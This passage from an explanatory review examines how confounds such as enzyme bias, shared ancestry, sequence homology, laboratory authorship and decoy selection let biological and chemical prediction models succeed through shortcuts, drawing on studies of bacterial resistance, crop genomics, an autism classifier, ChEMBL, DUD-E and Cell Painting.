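A bias model can cause the opposite error, removing a real signal. Some DNA that analysts classify as closed is slightly open, with transcription factors attached, so a bias model trained on it can learn their motifs. The larger network can then fit the data without learning those motifs, and they disappear from the corrected scores along with the artefacts.

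To guard against this, Pampari and colleagues train the bias model only on background regions with few cuts. They start with regions that have less than 0.8 times the cut count marking off the weakest 1% of peaks, then run TF-MODISco on the trained model's scores. If any transcription factor's motif appears in either the count or the profile scores, they lower the 0.8 and train again. The bias model is also too small to learn patterns that extend over long distances. At the CTCF site in GM12878, the final bias model gave the CTCF motif no detectable weight. McAnany and colleagues used TF-MODISco in the same way on their MNase bias model and found no transcription factor motifs.

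The inspection relies on analysts recognising the motifs. They accept a bias model if its patterns resemble the enzyme's preference or simple repeats, so a model that had absorbed an undiscovered protein's motif could pass if that motif happened to look like either. In the fruit fly data, for example, the corrected network had learned that a repeat of the bases C and A creates a dip about 50 bases wide in the cuts, with slightly higher counts on either side. The Tn5 bias model had also learned a pattern resembling a CA repeat. McAnany and colleagues consider the two distinct. When they replaced 712 of the repeats with random bases in a simulation, the predicted dip disappeared and the total count hardly changed.

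The simulation shows that the network uses the repeat, but it cannot show whether a protein causes the dip or some of Tn5's preference survived the correction. Pampari and colleagues found that enzyme bias also changes the profile while barely changing the total. Earlier laboratory work independently supports the protein explanation because it found that CA repeats boost transcription factor binding and gene-regulating activity, but it does not show that the repeats cause this dip.

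The runs of A in the yeast results need similar caution because MNase preferentially cuts DNA rich in A and T. The corrected network identified 12,791 of these runs, compared with 656 Abf1 and 760 Reb1 motifs. Runs of A resist bending, and other researchers have often found them between nucleosomes, which suggests that their effect is real. But no known yeast transcription factor binds them, so ChIP-seq cannot confirm them as it can confirm Abf1 sites. Editing runs of A in living yeast and measuring the nucleosomes would be a better test.

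### Predictions that reveal too much DNA

In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* (2026), Cakmakci and Li looked for a more general sign that predicted profiles differ from real ones. They trained a second kind of network to fill in hidden DNA bases from a profile and the bases that remained visible. The easier the hidden bases are to guess, the more information the profile contains about the sequence. They gave this network ATAC-seq profiles measured in GM12878 cells, then profiles predicted by a plain network and by AlphaGenome, a much larger model that predicts thousands of kinds of genomic measurement. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

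| Profile supplied | Correct with all DNA hidden | Correct with 10–20% of DNA hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | About 45% |
| Measured | About 50% | About 68% |
| Predicted | About 68–72% | About 99% or more |

The predicted profiles revealed much more of the DNA sequence than the measured ones did, even outside peaks and in shuffled sequences. Some gap is expected, because a network's prediction is a fixed function of the sequence, whereas a measurement includes random scatter that obscures the sequence. The enzyme's preference cannot fully explain the gap, because the measured profiles contain it too. Cakmakci and Li recommend interpreting the results conservatively.

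ChromBPNet was a partial exception. Its corrected profiles revealed about as much of the DNA as the measured profiles did. Profiles from its Tn5 bias model revealed nearly as much as those from the plain network. This suggests that modeling enzyme bias and biology in separate training stages affects more than the list of motifs.

Cakmakci and Li also built a program that edits a finished prediction until it reveals less DNA. The edits narrowed the gap for AlphaGenome and the plain network but worsened the predictions' fit to the measured profiles, especially in the strongest peaks. ChromBPNet's corrected profiles also fitted the measurements worse than those of the other networks. A successful correction should worsen the fit, because the measured profiles still contain Tn5's preference. A developer who chose a network by this fit would therefore favour one that had kept the enzyme's bias,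 just as the pooled score in the two-hospital example favoured the model that relied on scanner marks.

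## Shared ancestry mistaken for cause

Ancestry can confound a dataset even if one careful laboratory processes every sample on the same day. Relatives inherit long stretches of DNA from the same ancestors, so they share thousands of variants unrelated to the trait under study. If the trait is common in one branch of a family tree and rare in another, any variant that identifies the branch will predict the trait.

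### Eight bacteria and one event

Suppose a laboratory sequences eight bacteria and tests each one against an antibiotic. Their family tree looks like this:

```
                        ancestor
                       /        \
        gene r and               no change
     variant h appear                |
              |                      |
         /   |   |   \          /   |   |   \
        1    2   3    4        5    6   7    8
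 r      +    +   +    +        -    -   -    -
 h      +    +   +    +        -    -   -    -
           resistant              susceptible
```

Gene r makes an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic. Variant h is a harmless change to one DNA letter elsewhere. Both happened to appear on the same branch of the family tree, and all four descendants inherited both because bacteria reproduce by dividing. Variant h is a lineage marker, meaning that it identifies a branch without causing the trait.

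A model can predict resistance in these eight bacteria perfectly from either r or h, and the data contain nothing that favours r. A branch of a real evolutionary tree carries many harmless variants for each cause of resistance, so a model is more likely to rely on a harmless one.

The sample also looks larger than it is. If the bacteria were unrelated, a harmless variant carried by four of them would match the four resistant ones by luck once in 70 tries. With 400 resistant and 400 susceptible bacteria, a chance match would be practically impossible. But these bacteria are related, and the match required only one coincidence: h appeared on the same branch as r. Sequencing hundreds more descendants of the two branches would repeat that coincidence without adding independent evidence. An exception would help, such as a bacterium on the right that picked up r from a neighbour, as bacteria often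 do, or one on the left that lost it.

Resistance helps a bacterial strain spread, and the strain's harmless variants spread with it. Laboratories mostly sequence bacteria that made people ill, often in rich countries, so large parts of the evolutionary tree go unsampled. As a result, genome collections tend to contain few strains that have the resistance without the variants or the variants without the resistance. Evolutionary biologists have had statistical corrections for shared descent since at least the 1970s, but people who train models to predict resistance rarely use them.

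### Resistance in 24,000 bacterial genomes

Yu, Wheeler and Barquist (2025), in *Biased sampling driven by bacterial population structure confounds machine learning prediction*, measured how much harm such gaps do. They gathered more than 24,000 genomes from five species that cause disease in people: *Escherichia coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, *Salmonella enterica*, *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Laboratory tests had shown which strains resisted which of 27 antibiotics. The input for each strain was its single-letter variants in the genes that the whole species shares, plus a record of which other genes it had. The model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, an approach that usually does well at this task.

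The team drew a family tree for each species and split it at the deepest forks into clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, like either half of the eight-bacteria tree. In the first training design, the team paired two clades and set aside 20 resistant and 20 susceptible strains from one of them for testing. They trained on the rest, but left out either all the resistant or all the susceptible strains from the tested clade. The other clade still contained both kinds, so a model could have learned to recognize resistance from it. As a control, the team removed strains from the other clade instead, in the same way.

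A model that only recognised the clade would make predictable errors. If it had seen only susceptible strains from the test clade in training, it would label all 40 test strains susceptible. Its recall (the share of susceptible strains it finds) would be 100%, but its precision (the share of its "susceptible" labels that are right) would be 50%. If it had seen only resistant strains, it would label nearly everything resistant, and its recall would be very low.

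The real models erred in the same directions. Leaving out resistant strains gave high recall and low precision for susceptible strains, and leaving out susceptible strains gave the opposite. The control cuts did not have this effect. The first error, calling resistant strains susceptible, is more dangerous for a patient, because a doctor who trusts the prediction will prescribe a drug that doesn't work. The errors also appeared when the test clade had both kinds of strain in lopsided proportions, which is closer to real collections.

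The AUROC was much lower than under a random split. The training samples were the same, so the difference can be attributed to the test set. In the random split, any strains missing from training were also missing from the test set, so a model could score well by recognising the clade, just as the model in the two-hospital example scored well by recognising the hospital.

The second design tested whether more data would solve such problems. The team added the strains from all the remaining clades and kept the gap in the test clade. The AUROC improved, but the extreme errors in precision and recall remained. The extra genomes added examples of resistance but did not break the link between the test clade and a single outcome.

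Yu and colleagues call their training sets pathological, and few real collections are missing all the resistant strains from a branch. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does. The team also chose LightGBM's settings using all the samples, including the ones later used for testing, which probably inflated the models' measured performance.

They trained 6,740 models, and then trained another to predict the AUROC of each from the species, drug class, sample size, distance between clades and type of gap. This second model's SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, confirmed that the deliberate gaps lowered performance. They also showed large effects of drug class, sometimes in opposite directions in different species, and worse performance in Gram-negative bacteria, which have a second, outer membrane. Yu and colleagues suggest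 that the membrane is responsible. This is a guess, and ancestry weakens it too, because the three Gram-negative species in the study are close relatives and have much else in common.

### Different branches, different genes

The same team then trained a separate model on each clade to see which variants the models relied on. They compared the ten most important features for each clade, then as many of the top features as it took to reach half of the total SHAP score. Very few features appeared on more than one clade's list.

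Mutations in several genes are known to cause resistance to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. One of these genes, *parC*, was among the strongest predictors in most clades of *E. coli* and *S. aureus*, but another, *gyrA*, was among them in only one clade of *S. aureus*. In other clades of *E. coli* and *S. enterica*, the strongest predictors included *kdgR*, which regulates other genes, *mobB*, which helps DNA move between cells, and genes with no known function. A researcher with data from only one of those clades could easily have reported *kdgR* as a new resistance gene.

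Lineage markers are the most likely explanation for much of the mismatch, but Yu and colleagues also give others. Different clades may really become resistant in different ways. Each model had only a few strong predictors, which limits overlap, and distant clades share fewer variants. The chosen features might also have missed changes inside genes that only some strains carry, but the results were similar when they used short DNA sequences as features instead on 1,429 *K. pneumoniae* genomes.

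Whether a lineage marker is a problem depends on what the model is for. If every strain in a lineage resists a drug, a model that recognises the lineage will predict resistance correctly, and a health agency can use it to track where resistant strains are spreading. According to Yu and colleagues, such a model will not show how resistance works. It will also fail on lineages it has never seen, and on resistant strains that emerge from a previously susceptible lineage, which is the case a health agency would most want to be warned about.

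### Crops predicted from their relatives

Plant breeders have a similar problem. To save years of field trials, they measure a trait such as yield in some plants, record each plant's DNA at thousands of positions called markers, and train a model to predict the trait in untested plants. Breeders call this genomic prediction. Deep neural networks rarely beat simple linear methods at it, even though they can represent gene effects that appear only in combination.

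Ubbens, Parkin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks for genomic prediction do not estimate marker effects*, suspected that the networks were mostly judging how closely plants were related. To test this, they hid the marker values. For two plants u and v, the network received a string of ones and zeros, with one entry for each marker j:

φ_j(u, v) = 1 if u_j = v_j, and 0 otherwise

The network also received the measured trait of plant v and predicted the trait of plant u. Its input showed whether the two plants matched at a marker, but not which DNA letter either had there. To predict the trait of a new plant, the team paired it with every plant in the training set and averaged the predictions.

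They tried this on a varied panel of 320 lentil lines, 230 lentils from two crosses, 2,536 plants of *Brassica carinata* (an oilseed crop) and 2,403 Iranian wheats. The match-only network did not do significantly worse than DeepGS, the same kind of network with full access to the markers, on any of these datasets. A linear method called GBLUP, which predicts each plant from its overall relatedness to the others, did about as well as the other methods.

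Ubbens and colleagues explain the result as shortcut learning. The few positions that affect a trait give the network a small, noisy signal during training. High-yielding plants tend to be related and share large blocks of DNA, which the network can detect much more easily.

Their title claims slightly more than the experiment proves. Equal accuracy shows that a network doesn't need the marker values, but the ordinary network might still have used them. The match-only network's input also showed where on the genome two plants differed, so it could have learned that a mismatch at one position goes with a large difference in yield. That would be a finding about that position as well as about relatedness.

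Saha, Morshedian and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction*, examined part of this objection. Breeders' markers are so dense that an important position is usually inherited with its neighbours, so a pattern of matches around it might reveal it. The team removed markers and found that the match-only method worked with only 20% of them, in 459 canola lines and 324 lentil lines. They concluded that the network was not relying on linked neighbours. But 20% leaves about 3,200 markers in canola and 2,700 in lentils, which may be enough to track the large blocks of DNA that plants in a breeding programme inherit.

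The predictions can still be useful, because relatedness alone gives a breeder a reasonable ranking of the training plants' relatives. But the markers with the highest attribution scores in such a network may only identify successful families, so publishing them as genes for yield is risky.

### An autism test that detected ancestry

Human geneticists have known for decades that shared ancestry can be mistaken for cause, but they can still miss it. *Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder using gene pathway analysis* (Skafidas, Testa and colleagues, 2014; published online in 2012) described a classifier that used 237 single-letter variants to distinguish people with autism from people without it. Its reported accuracy was 85.6% on held-out people of northern and western European descent and about 72% on a separate set of autism cases and controls.

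The classifier was a weighted sum of variants, so the team could see which ones affected its output most. These were eight variants in three genes, *KCNMB4*, *GNAO1* and *GRM5*. Skafidas and colleagues described some as raising the risk of autism and others as protecting against it, and suggested that their results had implications for detecting, treating and preventing the condition.

The 85.6% accuracy was barely above the 85.3% that a program would have scored by diagnosing everyone with autism, since 243 of the 285 people in that test had it. The second test was more informative. The classifier was right for about 71% of the cases and 72% of the controls, so it did separate the two groups, but these figures don't show which differences between them it used.

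The cases in the training data came from an American autism research collection that included European Americans of many backgrounds. The controls came from a survey of genetic differences between populations and were Utah residents of northern and western European descent. Skafidas and colleagues knew that variants differ between populations, so they kept only the people whose DNA most resembled the Utah group. The match was rough because they assigned people to populations using the 30 most typical variants of each. They considered using the patients' relatives as controls, which would have given the best available match for ancestry, but decided against it out of a reasonable concern that relatives might carry some of the same risk variants.

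T. Grant Belgard and three colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles re-examined the classifier. They had no access to the complete set of variants, so they worked with the strongest ones. Belgard (2013) explains in *Save your money* that, in a new dataset, these variants were equally common in people with and without autism, but their frequencies differed markedly between eastern and western Europeans. A classifier rebuilt from them diagnosed autism in about 30% of people who had it, about 30% of people who didn't, and about 30% of a group of Finns from an unrelated study, but in far fewer western Europeans.

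According to the letter quoted in Discover Magazine's *Genetic test for autism criticized*, the supposed risk variants were more common in northeastern Europe than in the northwest, and the supposed protective variants showed the reverse. The difference between people with and without autism disappeared when the critics compared relatives, who have nearly the same ancestry.

The second test did not reveal the error because, as Belgard notes, the east–west difference confounded the validation as well as the training. The cases came from another varied group of European Americans and the controls from a group of British people born in 1958. DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem with COVID-19 detectors, where an outside dataset shared some of the first one's confounds.

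The Melbourne team disagreed, arguing that ancestry mattered mainly when the classifier used few variants, and that with all 237 it accounted for less than 6% of the difference in scores. They also retrained the classifier on a pool of European and American groups and reported 66% accuracy. But each group in the pool supplied only cases or only controls, so the classifier could still have relied on any difference between the groups. The team accepted that the test was unsuitable for general screening. About one American child in 88 had an autism diagnosis at the time, and at that rate only 2.8% of the people the test flagged would have autism.

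In a larger study, *Response to 'Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder using gene pathway'*, Robinson, Howrigan and colleagues (2014) reported that they could not reproduce the accuracy in an independent sample. Yong, in *Genetic Test for Autism Refuted*, describes this result as showing that the markers did not accurately predict autism. In a reply, *Response to Robinson et al*, Skafidas, Testa and colleagues (2015) note that the critics blamed differences in ancestry and in how often the genotyping machines could read each position. The second is a batch effect, so the classifier may have had two confounds.

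Later genetic research makes the original claim look even less plausible. Common variants contribute to autism, but *Prenatal genomics and autism* describes each one's effect as negligible and says that nobody can yet use them to work out an individual's risk. Given such small effects, large weights on a handful of common variants should have been a warning sign.

### Copies of the same sequence in training and test data

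Ancestry also links sequences within a single genome. Cells occasionally copy a stretch of DNA to a new place, and the copies accumulate different mutations over millions of years. Sequences that descend from the same original are homologous. When a model is trained to predict the activity of DNA sequences, one copy can end up in the training data and another in the test data. The common precaution of holding out whole chromosomes does not prevent this, because copies can be on different chromosomes.

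Abdul Muntakim Rafi and colleagues measured the effect in *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* (2025), using models that predict human gene expression from DNA. Performance on a test sequence varied with its similarity to the training sequences. They point out that a model could predict the expression of a near-copy of a training sequence by memorisation alone, without having learned anything about gene regulation.

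This is leakage, but it can lead to the same false discovery as a lineage marker. Recent copies share nearly all their bases, so a model can recognise the family from any of them. A motif it extracts may be inherited sequence that has no function.

Rafi and colleagues wrote a program, hashFrag, to address this problem. It uses BLAST, a standard search tool, to find pairs of sequences that might be similar, and gives each pair an alignment score, which rises with the length and quality of the match. Pairs above a chosen score count as homologous. A user can then remove test sequences that are homologous to training sequences, or build a new split in which no homologous pair is divided between the training and test sets. If sequence A is homologous to B, and B to C, all three have to go in the same set, even if A and C are quite different.

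The third and most informative use is to grade each test sequence by its highest similarity score against any training sequence, so the user can compare performance at different levels of similarity. A model that has learned how regulation works should do nearly as well on the least similar sequences, while one that has memorised families will get steadily worse as similarity falls. According to the preprint, splits made this way can also improve the models.

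No universal threshold defines when sequences are "too similar". *SpanSeq*, which describes another splitting program, notes that how far similar sequences have similar functions depends on the problem. *QMAP*, a benchmark for short proteins that kill microbes, sets the limit at 60% identity between any test sequence and any training sequence. *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* uses a much stricter rule, discarding a training sequence if at least 5% of it matches a test sequence and the matching part is at least 30% identical.

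*mRNABench*, a benchmark for models of messenger RNA, compared similarity-aware splits with random splits and found that no similarity-aware method consistently lowered scores. Splitting by homology lowered scores most on tasks such as predicting where in the cell a protein goes, a trait that related genes tend to share. For predicting where proteins bind to RNA, separating sequences by short shared patterns mattered more, probably because the binding sites are only a few letters long.

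A clean split can also become contaminated later, because developers often enlarge a protein training set by searching databases for relatives of its sequences. *Developing SCL2205* reports that doing this for 10% of the training sequences produced a 5.2% overlap with the test set. Large protein models are even harder to test fairly. Their initial training covers so many of the known proteins that independent test sequences are difficult to find, according to *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*.

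### Holding out clades and comparing with the tree

For bacteria, the equivalent precaution is to keep whole clades out of the training set and test on them. A marker that identifies a clade in the training data doesn't help the model on a clade absent from that data, so the score measures how well the model predicts without recognising the lineage. Yu and colleagues recommend this test for any model that predicts resistance.

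A lower score on new strains does not prove that a model relied on ancestry. *Quantitative prediction of disinfectant tolerance in Listeria monocytogenes using whole genome sequencing* (Gmeiner, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) kept related strains of this food-contaminating bacterium together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Its model predicted tolerance to a common disinfectant with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on tolerant and susceptible strains) of 0.97. On strains from three other studies, the same type of model scored 0.93, 0.78 and 0.60.

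The team traced most of the worst result to the labels. The model had classified nearly every strain as tolerant if it carried a gene for a pump that expels the disinfectant, and as susceptible otherwise. Laboratories measure tolerance in different ways, so the other studies may have used different cutoffs. When the team relabelled the worst dataset by whether each strain had such a gene, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.97. That rise was almost guaranteed, because the new labels nearly matched the model's rule. But the rule has a plausible mechanism behind it, which a lineage marker would lack.

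A second safeguard is to check how well the family tree alone predicts the trait, without machine learning. Phylogenetic placement finds where a new genome belongs on the tree and gives it the trait of its nearest relatives. In the eight-bacteria example, it would get every strain right. Other researchers have used placement to predict antibiotic resistance, and Yu and colleagues propose it as a baseline for new models. If a complicated model does no better, it may only be reproducing the tree, and its list of important genes deserves little trust. GBLUP can serve as a similar baseline for crops.

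### Mixed-effect models

Geneticists who want to know which variants cause a trait, as opposed to predicting it, usually put relatedness into the equation. A mixed-effect model tests one variant at a time. It describes the trait of organism i as

y_i = μ + β·x_i + g_i + ε_i

Here x_i is 1 if the organism carries the variant and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the variant's effect. The term g_i stands for everything else the organism inherited, and ε_i for noise. Ordinary regression leaves out g_i and treats all the organisms as independent. The mixed model assumes instead that relatives have similar values of g:

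Cov(g_i, g_j) = σ_g² · K_ij

K_ij measures how alike the DNA of organisms i and j is, and σ_g² is the variance of the inherited background. Researchers commonly calculate K as XXᵀ, where X is the table of markers with one row per organism.

The eight bacteria show what this does. In the simplest case, K is 1 for two bacteria on the same branch and 0 for two on different branches, so all the members of a branch have the same g. If a branch has n members, the variance of its average trait is

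σ_g² + σ_ε²/n

The second term, which comes from noise, shrinks as n grows, but the first does not, because sequencing more members never gives a second value of g. If the bacteria were independent, the whole variance would shrink, to (σ_g² + σ_ε²)/n. The estimated effect of h is the difference between the two branch averages, so its variance is twice as large. Setting σ_g² and σ_ε² to 1 gives:

| Bacteria per branch | Variance of the effect, relatedness ignored | Variance in the mixed model |
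|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

Someone who ignores relatedness becomes almost certain about h as the collection grows, but under the mixed model the uncertainty stays the same. Adding strains from the same few branches therefore provides little information about h.

The same machinery can predict traits. GBLUP drops the single variant and estimates the inherited backgrounds of all the plants together:

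ĝ = [I + (XXᵀ)⁻¹ · σ_ε²/σ_g²]⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of measured traits, relative to their average, and I is the identity matrix. The formula estimates each plant's trait using its relatives' measurements, giving more weight to more similar relatives and less weight to all of them when the measurements are noisy. Saha and colleagues note that the match-only network works in much the same way.

The correction can hide a true cause. In the eight bacteria, gene r follows the branches exactly as h does, so the mixed model discounts both r, the true cause, and h, the marker. It can recover r only if the collection contains exceptions, such as a bacterium on the right that gained r or one on the left that lost it. Reshetnikov, Bykova and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature selection and aggregation for antibiotic resistance GWAS in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* that lasso, a regression that forces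 most variants' weights to zero, has done as well as mixed models or better in simulations of bacterial data.

In tuberculosis, which that study examined, treatment adds another confound. Doctors give patients several drugs together, so strains that resist one often resist others. A mutation in the gene *katG* makes the bacterium resistant to isoniazid and usually appears before rifampicin resistance. A model trained to predict rifampicin resistance can therefore give weight to *katG*, even though the mutation causes resistance to a different drug.

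Reshetnikov and colleagues compared several variant-selection methods by checking how many of the selected mutations were already known to cause resistance to the drug. ABESS, an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of variants that explains the data, was the best by this measure, but it predicted resistance less accurately than the regression methods that selected worse sets of mutations.

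## Traces of the researcher in chemistry and materials data

Molecules in a chemical database come in families created by chemists. A medicinal chemist who finds a compound that acts on a protein usually makes dozens of variations on it, keeping the core and changing the attached groups. The laboratory publishes the series, and curators copy it into a collection such as ChEMBL, a public database of measurements on drug-like molecules. Each molecule is there because a research group cared about a particular protein, knew how to make that kind of structure, and got a result worth publishing.

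Researchers' choices can correlate with the label a model is trained to predict. Published measurements of binding strength tend to come from papers that found strong binders, according to the 2022 review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*. In materials science, research groups specialise, and some porous crystals, such as UiO-66 and MIL-101, even carry their laboratory's initials in their names (Jablonka, 2026, *Clever Materials*). Because journals prefer improvements, a material's year of publication can also correlate with its performance. A model could therefore identify the group or period and predict the property from the results typical of it. Anyone who then interpreted the features the model relies on as rules of chemistry would be mistaking a laboratory's habits for chemical relationships.

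### Recognising the chemist

*Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) recalls an experienced chemist who glanced at a set of compounds and said "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule". To test whether a model could do the same, Blevins and Quigley selected the 1,815 authors in ChEMBL with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each. They presumed that most authors this prolific run laboratories, so each name roughly represents a group. They encoded each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small arrangements of atoms it contains, and trained the decision-tree program LightGBM to predict the author.

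The train-test split grouped molecules by scaffold, meaning the rings at a molecule's core and the chains that join them. The model's first choice was one of the paper's authors for 27% of the test molecules, and one of its top five choices was right for 60%. Guessing from how often each author appears would have been right for 0.03% with one choice and 0.15% with five. Some chemists were much easier to recognise than others. Carrie Haskell-Luevano's group makes large ring-shaped molecules from unusual amino acids, and the model's first choice was right for 75.5% of them.

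Blevins and Quigley then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Its inputs were the 1,815 author probabilities for the molecule and a code identifying the protein, with no fingerprint. A molecule counted as active if a concentration of one micromolar or less produced half the measured effect. The table gives averages over five random splits by scaffold. Average precision summarises how many of a model's top-ranked molecules are active. Random guessing would score about 0.25, because about a quarter of the examples were active.

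| What the model received | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight and protein code | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein code | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein code | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein code | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The AUROCs varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the 0.004 gap between authors and fingerprints is not meaningful. Fingerprints had slightly higher average precision.

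### How much chemistry the author probabilities contain

Blevins and Quigley conclude that much of what a simple model seems to learn about chemistry could be knowledge of which laboratories work on which proteins. They describe their second model as one that "never sees molecular structure at all". That goes too far, because the first model calculates the author probabilities from the fingerprint:

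molecule → fingerprint → 1,815 author probabilities → predicted activity

Author probabilities, which score how strongly a compound resembles the work of each of 1,815 laboratories, describe the compound in fair detail. Blevins and Quigley tested this by choosing some of the bits in a shorter fingerprint and training a simple model to recover each one from these probabilities. The median AUROC was about 0.9.

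The activity model could therefore have used the laboratory probabilities in two ways. Suppose a compound has a high probability of coming from laboratory K, which publishes strong blockers of a certain enzyme. The model may have learned only that K's compounds tend to be active, and would then predict activity against that enzyme for any compound resembling them. Or K's compounds may share a group of atoms that fits the enzyme, in which case a high probability for K indicates that the group is present and the model is using real chemistry indirectly. Both explanations give the same prediction, so this benchmark cannot distinguish them, and the near-equal scores do not show which one applies to a model trained on fingerprints.

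One control would be to replace the predicted authors with the actual names on the paper, which are not calculated from a molecule's structure. Another would be to sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by similarity, ignoring who made them, and use the probabilities of belonging to each group. If these predicted activity as well as the author probabilities did, the result would not be specific to authors. Blevins and Quigley propose a split that puts all of an author's molecules in either the training set or the test set, but report no results from one. Their fingerprint model was also weak, and a better model of structure might outperform the author probabilities.

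### Bibliographies of materials

Jablonka ran a similar experiment on five sets of materials. Two covered metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), which are porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic links. The others covered perovskites (crystals used in solar cells), battery materials, and TADF emitters (molecules that give off light in some displays). For each set, one model predicted the property directly from chemical descriptors, such as average atomic size. A second predicted the source paper's authors, journal and year from the same descriptors, and a third predicted the property from the second model's predictions alone.

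| Task | Entries | Model given only the guessed bibliography |
|---|---|---|
| Is this MOF among the 10% most heat-stable? | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the direct model |
| Is this perovskite cell among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model |
| Does this MOF survive removal of its solvent? | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, above the baseline and below the direct model |
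| What wavelength does this TADF emitter give off? | 2,119 | Error between those of the direct model and the baseline |
| What is this battery material's capacity? | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the average |

The two results near 0.90 are the weakest evidence, although they look the most alarming. If 10% of materials belong to the top group, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Jablonka's baseline was a program that answers "yes" at random for 10% of materials, which is right in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases. Compared with that baseline, an accuracy of 0.90 looks like a real gain. The next table compares both programs with an imaginary detector that works fairly well, using 1,000 materials of which 100 are in the top group.

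| Rule | Top materials found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" at random for 10% | 10 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Imaginary detector | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

For perovskites, neither the bibliographic model nor the direct one was more accurate than always answering "no", so their shared accuracy of 0.90 is not evidence that the direct model relied on authorship. For heat-stable MOFs, the direct model cut the error rate from about 10% to 7.7%, and the bibliographic model only to 9.9%. But as the imaginary detector shows, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 can still be useful, so judging the models requires another measure.

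Jablonka did try others and reports that the result depends on the choice. For heat stability, the bibliographic model's apparent success shrinks or disappears under a different measure, or when the models predict the decomposition temperature itself. The result for solvent removal is more robust, since the bibliographic model beat the simple baselines on every measure and came close to the direct model on precision, the share of its positive answers that were right. Solvent removal and the TADF emitters are better evidence than the headline figures, though they show only a partial effect.

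For the TADF emitters, Jablonka also ran the control missing from the ChEMBL experiment, giving a model the actual authors, journal and year. It did about as well as the model that had only guesses. Real names do not encode a molecule's structure the way calculated probabilities do, so here the source itself carried information about the wavelength. Some of that information may have come from individual papers, because Jablonka split the entries at random and emitters from one paper could be in both the training and test sets.

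For batteries, models could identify authors and journals from a material's composition only moderately well, and could predict the year somewhat better than guessing the average. This information did not help predict capacity. Similarly, the X-ray machine used at Mount Sinai indicated the department but hardly predicted pneumonia.

### Choosing the molecules that do not bind

Researchers also leave traces in the negative examples they pick. Laboratories publish few failures, so people who build benchmarks for drug discovery often have to add decoys, compounds that presumably don't bind to the target protein. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark, contains 22,886 known binders for 102 proteins and more than a million decoys. Its builders matched the decoys to the binders in general physical properties. To avoid including decoys that actually bind, they also ranked the candidates by structural similarity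 to each binder and discarded the most similar 75%, which made the decoys easy to recognise.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, found that neural networks trained on three-dimensional pictures of a molecule in a protein's binding site made almost no use of the protein. Such networks had seemed able to learn, in general, how molecules and proteins fit together. The team's networks had an average AUROC of 0.98. In a signal-removed test, the team replaced the whole protein with a single dummy atom and trained again. The average was still 0.98, and the AUROC stayed above 0.9 for all 102 proteins. Networks trained with the protein also did just as well when the team removed it only at the test.

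Two biases in the data made this possible. Binders for the same protein resemble each other because chemists make them in series, which Chen and colleagues call analogue bias. Decoy bias is the pattern left by the rule used to select decoys. To separate the two biases, the team built a second test in which the decoys for each protein were binders of the other 101 proteins. The table gives the average AUROC of networks that received only the molecules.

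| Protein used in testing | Original decoys | Other proteins' binders as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

With the new decoys, a network trained on one protein's molecules scored at chance on proteins with an unrelated function. The original decoys had raised that score to 0.618, and some cases were much worse. Networks trained on 11 different proteins identified the binders of COMT, an enzyme unrelated to any of them, with AUROCs above 0.9.

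The network that scored 0.927 in the top row can help a chemist find more compounds like the known binders. But neither that score nor a map of the atoms the network weighted most heavily would support a claim that it had learned the physics of binding. Chen and colleagues also tested two published networks trained on measured protein–molecule complexes instead of DUD-E. The two networks had average AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.632 on DUD-E, no better than the 0.725 of AutoDock Vina, an older program that estimates binding with a physics-based formula.

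### Counting cells

Some drug researchers use a method called Cell Painting to describe a compound by what it does to cells. They treat cells with the compound, stain several cell parts with fluorescent dyes, photograph the cells, and use software to measure well over a thousand features of shape, texture and brightness. Models trained on these features have predicted the results of many other laboratory tests, which suggested that the pictures contained much information about how each compound works.

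In *Counting cells can accurately predict small-molecule bioactivity benchmarks*, Seal, Dee and colleagues (2026) noticed that many of the best-predicted tests measured whether cells survive or multiply. They gave models only the number of cells in the picture and compared them with the published models. On a benchmark of 209 tests, the cell count gave an average AUROC of 0.68. A neural network with the full set of Cell Painting features scored about the same, and a larger network trained directly on the images scored 0.73. A cutoff on the cell count alone predicted 66 of the 209 tests with a balanced accuracy above 0.70. All but two of those 66 measured whether a compound stops tumour cells from growing.

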